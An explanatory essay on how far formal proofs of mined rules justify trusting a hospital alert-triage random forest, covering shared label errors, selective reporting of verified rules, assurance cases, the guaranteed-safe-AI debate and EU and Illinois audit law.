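Suppose a hospital is considering a forest that decides whether a nurse or a doctor answers each alert. The developer has proved that the forest obeys a mined rule, "if blood oxygen is at most 75%, call a doctor". To conclude from this that the hospital can trust the forest on its wards, someone has to accept five premises:

1. The proof is correct and applies to the model that will run on the wards.
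2. The rule is right.
3. The patients on those wards fall within the proof's scope.
4. The rules together cover the serious hazards.
5. The people who rely on the rules understand them.

The proof supports only part of the first premise. The rest of that premise and the other four need other evidence. If an auditor is 90% sure of each premise and they are independent, the chance that all five are true is 0.9⁵, or about 59%. If they aren't independent, it could be anywhere from 50% to 90%. If any premise is false, the proof is no longer a reason to trust the forest, though the forest may still be safe.

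### What would support each premise

Checking the proof certificate guards against bugs in the verifier, but showing that the proof describes the right model is harder. *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety* (Dickson, 2024) gives the example of someone who uses a chatbot over the internet and cannot know whether a proof matches the system at the other end. A hospital that runs the forest on its own computers is in a better position, because the developer can publish a fingerprint of the model file (a short code that changes if the file does) with the proof, and the hospital can recompute it after installation and compare the two.

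But the fingerprint doesn't cover the software around the model. If that software averages each measurement over five minutes, a patient's blood oxygen may have just dropped to 74% while the forest still receives an average of 85%, so the rule doesn't apply. To find such problems, the hospital could replay raw recordings through the installed system and check the rule against the original readings.

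The second premise depends on knowledge from outside the model, such as physiology or what later happened to similar patients. That knowledge can be hard to get. Galois' *Specifications Don't Exist*, written from the point of view of people who verify software for a living, argues that few systems have a natural specification and that those few are unrepresentative.

To check the third premise, the hospital can count how many of its own recent alerts fall inside the scope. If 940 out of 1,000 do, the proof doesn't apply to the other 60. The share can change after the hospital buys new monitors or admits different patients. People may also adapt to the system. *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues, 2024) mentions that human drivers may become more aggressive around self-driving cars once used to them, which would undermine safety figures from earlier tests. The hospital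 should keep counting while the forest is in use.

Clinicians could provide evidence for the fourth premise by listing hazards from incident reports before they see the rules. Any listed hazard without a matching rule is a gap, and rare emergencies will often lack one. Other hazards lie outside the model. For example, the forest may correctly call a doctor who is busy in an operating theatre, and no rule about the forest's output would prevent that.

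The fifth premise may not hold. In one experiment, people judged only 45% of temporal rules correctly. The hospital could test its staff on invented patients, including some who narrowly miss a rule's conditions. A staff member who thinks the rule covers a patient with a blood oxygen level of 76% has misunderstood it, even if they can recite it.

### When the rule and the model share a mistake

A miner that learns from the model's training data also learns from the errors in that data. Suppose a hospital has 200 records of alerts with blood oxygen between 80% and 85%. During the day, staff recorded the severity of each alert correctly. At night, the software entered "low severity" by default, and nobody changed it.

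| | Alerts | Truly severe | Labelled severe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Day | 50 | 40 | 40 |
| Night | 150 | 120 | 0 |
| Total | 200 | 160 | 40 |

Of these alerts, 80% were actually severe, but 80% were labelled as not severe. A miner that requires a purity of 75% would propose the rule "if blood oxygen is from 80% to 85%, leave the alert to the nurse". A forest trained on the same records would probably learn the same pattern, and the verifier could then prove that the forest follows the rule. The forest would pass because the rule contains the same error, whereas checking it against a correct rule would have exposed the fault.

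Testing the rule on held-out records wouldn't help, because those records have the same faulty labels. Repairing AutoSpec's flawed statistical bound wouldn't help either, because the repaired bound would only limit how often the rule disagrees with those labels.

Random errors do much less damage than errors that all go in the same direction in one part of the data. If staff had mislabelled one record in ten at random, 148 of the 200 would still have the label "severe", and nothing in the labels would lead the miner to leave these patients to the nurse.

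The easiest check is to mine the day and night records separately, which requires no new data. The two sets would give opposite rules, showing that something is wrong. But this works only if someone thinks to split the records by time of day.

Expert review can find the error without such a guess. Suppose clinicians examine ten of the 200 charts, chosen at random, without seeing the labels. They would find eight severe cases on average. If the labels were right, they would find two on average, and the chance of finding eight or more would be less than one in 10,000. Severity is partly a matter of judgement, so a real review would need more charts and several reviewers, but it could still use far fewer charts than the original data set contains.

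The hospital could also use later events as labels, such as whether the patient was in intensive care a day later. These labels don't depend on the faulty form, but treatment affects them, because a severely ill patient who got treatment in time may look like a mild case afterwards. Records from another hospital are useful too, unless that hospital uses the same software.

A clinician would probably reject this rule on reading it, because blood oxygen of 80% to 85% is dangerously low. But a rule about a less familiar combination of measurements might look reasonable, and then the charts would be better evidence than the reader's first impression.

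### Forty rules out of 400

A developer can also mislead customers with rules that are all correct. Suppose it mines 400 rules, the verifier proves 40 and finds counterexamples to the other 360, and the developer shows customers only the 40.

Proofs, unlike statistical bounds, need no correction for the number of rules tried, so each of the 40 proofs is just as valid as if the developer had tried no other rules. But customers who see only these 40 may draw wrong conclusions about the rest of the model's behavior, because the model appears to have obeyed every rule tried when it obeyed only one in ten.

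A success rate of 10% isn't necessarily bad. Many of the 360 rules may be wrong, or may fail only for inputs that never occur. But some of the counterexamples could reveal serious faults, and the customers haven't seen any of them. An auditor should therefore ask for:

- every rule the miner proposed, with the verifier's result
- the counterexample to each refuted rule, and the developer's reason for dismissing it
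- earlier versions of the 40 proved rules, in case the developer shrank the scope or added exceptions until the proof succeeded
- the number of recorded cases that meet each rule's precondition, since a rule with none may be vacuous
- the data and the miner's settings, so that the auditor can run it again
- the number of models the developer tried before choosing this one

An auditor would do better to start with the refuted rules that concern the worst hazards than to rely on a small random sample. If they examined 30 of the 360 refuted rules at random and found no real faults, there could still be about 30 among the rest, at 95% confidence.

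The number of models matters because many models can be about equally accurate and still behave differently. Vidal and Ferry (2026), in *Trustworthy Machine Learning through the Lens of Combinatorial Optimization*, see this as an opportunity for a developer to choose the fairest or most robust model without losing accuracy. The same approach makes sense for safety rules, which the doctor's and nurse's forests satisfied at very different alarm thresholds.

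A developer who trains 50 forests and keeps the one that passes verification has selected it for those rules, so its success is weaker evidence about hazards the rules don't mention. The auditor can test for this by checking the forest against a few rules the developer hasn't seen. The developer can make the results more convincing by giving the auditor the full list of rules before running the verifier.

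### One mined rule in an assurance case

Engineers who have to justify the safety of a whole system often write an assurance case, a structured argument that divides a main claim into smaller claims and links each one to evidence. For the hospital, the main claim might be "this forest is acceptably safe for sorting alerts on this ward". One smaller claim would be "it doesn't leave patients with dangerously low blood oxygen to the nurse".

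Suppose the hospital has corrected its labels and mined the data again, and the rule is now "if blood oxygen is from 80% to 85%, call a doctor". The table uses invented evidence to show how the rule could support the claim about low oxygen.

| Claim | Evidence | Remaining doubt |
|---|---|---|
| Most patients in this range need a doctor | After the chart review, 160 of 200 past alerts count as severe | The reviewers may share a mistaken idea of what is severe |
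| The forest calls a doctor for all of them within the scope | A proof certificate, checked by a second program | The formula may not describe the forest correctly |
| The installed system behaves like the forest in the proof | A matching fingerprint, and 500 raw recordings replayed without a violation | A software update could change how the system prepares its inputs |
| The system is safe for patients outside the scope | It calls a doctor by default, which happened for 60 of 1,000 recent alerts | The extra calls may take doctors away from other patients |
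| The forest also calls a doctor below 80% | None | The mined rule doesn't apply |

The last row shows a serious gap. The miner stopped at 80%, perhaps because there were few records below that level, so the rule doesn't cover a patient at 70%. The hospital needs another rule for those patients, which a clinician could write in a minute. Someone who saw only the mined rule and the word "verified" might not have noticed that the other rule was missing.

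The quality of an assurance case depends on how thoroughly someone has searched for doubts. The developer usually writes the case and has a reason to look for supporting evidence, so an auditor should try to add doubts to the table as well as check the ones already there.

### The dispute over guaranteed safety

Dalrymple and colleagues want developers of powerful AI systems to provide what they call a positive safety case, with a quantitative guarantee. They argue that testing alone can't provide one, because testers may fail to find a serious fault. Their proposal has three parts:

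- a safety specification, which defines what effects are acceptable
- a world model, which describes mathematically how the system affects its surroundings
- a verifier, which proves that the system meets the specification according to the world model, or limits the probability that it doesn't

A rule about whether patients come to harm would need a world model, but box rules for a forest don't, because they concern only the forest's inputs and outputs.

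The proposal ranks ways of obtaining specifications by how much safety each would provide if it worked, from level 0 (no specification) to level 7 (a complete account of everything people want). Hand-written rules for limited properties, such as the six hospital rules, are at level 3. Level 4 rules are written in logic but use neural networks to define human concepts, as Mangal and colleagues did when they used CLIP to define "metal". At level 5, AI systems write the parts of the specification and people audit every part. Mined rules could arguably reach level 5 too, but only after people had audited them all.

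Dalrymple and colleagues are cautious about learning specifications from data. They mainly discuss reward learning, in which an algorithm infers from people's behaviour how much they value different outcomes. Even unlimited data usually fits several answers, and the results can depend heavily on assumptions about how people make choices. They list Neider and Gavran's search for temporal formulas as a different approach, but several formulas usually fit the same data there too. They also warn that a rule that predicts harm well in ordinary situations may stop doing so when a capable system optimises for it.

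Dickson's main objection is that proofs apply to systems of symbols, not to the physical world. Engineers used formal verification on the software that landed the Perseverance rover on Mars, but the proof covered only software bugs, not the landing itself. By the figures he cites, about half of Mars missions have failed and software accounts for about 20% of the risk, so perfect software would reduce the failure rate only from 50% to about 40%.

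He finds it even less plausible that anyone could prove a DNA synthesis machine will never make something harmful. He argues that researchers would have to simulate a human body for years to predict the effects of a new virus. In 2022, a leading simulation covered 20 minutes in the life of one very simple cell. In *Formal Verification is Overrated*, Hatfield-Dodds similarly objects that such a proof would take "a thousand years of progress in microbiology".

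One reader of Dickson's post replied that the proposal also includes narrower goals, such as a machine that provably can't make certain known pathogens. The reply is fair, because checking a sequence against a list doesn't require a simulated body. But the narrower proof doesn't cover pathogens that aren't on the list, so the harder task is to justify the fourth premise, that the rules cover the serious hazards.

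*In Response to Critiques of Guaranteed Safe AI*, written by a co-author of the proposal, mainly argues that a world model can be accurate without being exact. For example, the model may state only that a temperature will stay below 50 degrees. If this is always true, a proof that relies on it is sound, even though nobody can predict the temperature itself.

The co-author also suggests proving safety for short periods. A complex controller runs only while the verifier can show that a simpler backup could still bring the system to safety, and otherwise the backup takes over. Short periods help because errors in the world model accumulate. Dalrymple and colleagues give a simple example in which the world model has a probability of at most ε of being wrong at each step. A property proved for n steps then holds in reality with a probability of at least

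(1 − ε)ⁿ

If ε is 0.1%, this is 99% for 10 steps but only 37% for 1,000.

These replies deal well with the demand for a perfect simulation, but someone still has to establish that the temperature stays below 50 degrees. Physics and measurements can support such a limit for a machine. It is much less clear what could support one for human behaviour, and a commenter on the reply asks how anyone would build a reliable model of human psychology.

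Another critic, to whom the original team had offered co-authorship, calls the proposal "vaporware" and asks for a working demonstration. The critic also thinks that monitoring a system in use is an excellent idea but would be pointless if the guarantee were real. Calling it pointless seems too strong, because the guarantee depends on the world model, and monitoring can show when that model no longer fits.

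More recent work tends to make narrower claims. *The Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2025) supports research on formal guarantees but acknowledges that current methods can't give strong assurance about how the most advanced AI systems will behave. *AI Security Priorities* (2026) recommends proofs of more specific properties, such as which files a process can read or which systems an agent can operate in, and predicts that AI coding tools will make these proofs easier to produce. *Foundation World Models for Agents that Learn, Verify, and Adapt Reliably* (2026) is more ambitious. It proposes agents that learn world models with a measurable error, but it describes a research direction, not a finished system.

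The best-funded test of these ideas may be Safeguarded AI, a programme that Dalrymple led at ARIA, a British government research agency. Its original aim was to show that advanced AI could work under mathematical guarantees in safety-critical areas. ARIA cancelled a planned machine-learning phase because it expected many of the required capabilities to arrive soon anyway (ARIA, 2025). The agency later moved the main focus of its applied work from physical systems to cybersecurity, according to its *Safeguarded AI* page.

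In *Safeguarded AI* (2026), the programme's new director, Ammann, still hopes to verify physical systems such as power grids. She writes that as proofs become easier to produce, trust will depend more on the specifications and assumptions, which people will have to audit carefully. She also lists as an open problem Dickson's question of whether a proof applies to the system the customer has.

Neither side disputes that people can prove claims about well-defined software, and a rule about a forest's output is such a claim. The proof that the forest calls a doctor when blood oxygen is at most 75% therefore stands despite Dickson's objection. The objection applies to anyone who treats that proof as a guarantee that patients with low oxygen will be safe.

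### What the law requires

The EU AI Act sets duties for "high-risk" systems, which include credit scoring and some systems for critical infrastructure, but it doesn't require formal specifications. Under Article 15, as adopted in 2024, these systems must have an appropriate level of accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity, and their instructions must state how accurate they are. Robustness includes coping with errors and faults, which can be done with measures such as backup systems.

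Article 11 and Annex IV of the EU AI Act require technical documentation on the system's design, data and testing, including signed and dated test reports. The "design specifications" that Annex IV also requires are descriptions of the system's general logic and main design choices, which a verifier couldn't check. A developer could include proofs as further evidence of robustness, but a proof of one rule wouldn't replace the accuracy figures.

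Article 10 requires training and test data to be as free of errors as possible, which should make mined rules less likely to inherit mistakes. Article 9 requires developers to test against measures and thresholds they set in advance. Forty rules that a developer picked after seeing the results would be poor evidence of such testing.

None of these duties applies yet. Cooley's *Digital AI Omnibus Delays Key Deadlines, Introduces New Rules* reports that an amending law, Regulation (EU) 2026/1744, came into force on 27 July 2026, days before many of the duties were due to start. They now start on 2 December 2027 for the uses listed in Annex III of the Act, such as credit scoring, according to *Digital Omnibus on Artificial Intelligence* by the Slovenian regulator AKOS. For AI built into regulated products such as machinery and lifts, they start on 2 August 2028, according to CADE's *AI Omnibus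 enters into force across the European Union*.

The business federation FEDIL explains that the delay gives time to put technical standards, guidelines and national authorities in place first. The standards may specify in more detail what evidence of robustness a developer should provide, and could give formal methods a larger role than the Act does.

Illinois has gone further on audits. Its Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act (SB 315) requires annual independent audits of large developers of frontier models, the most advanced general-purpose AI models, according to LegiScan's *IL SB0315*. The law concerns catastrophic risks, so it wouldn't normally cover a hospital's random forest. Skadden's *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (2026) describes what a developer's safety framework must contain, including thresholds for dangerous capabilities and measures to reduce risks, but mentions no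 requirement for formal specifications.

According to DLA Piper (2026), the law requires that auditors be independent and receive all necessary materials. If a developer covered by the law used verified rules as evidence of safety, an auditor could reasonably argue that these materials include the rules that failed verification.
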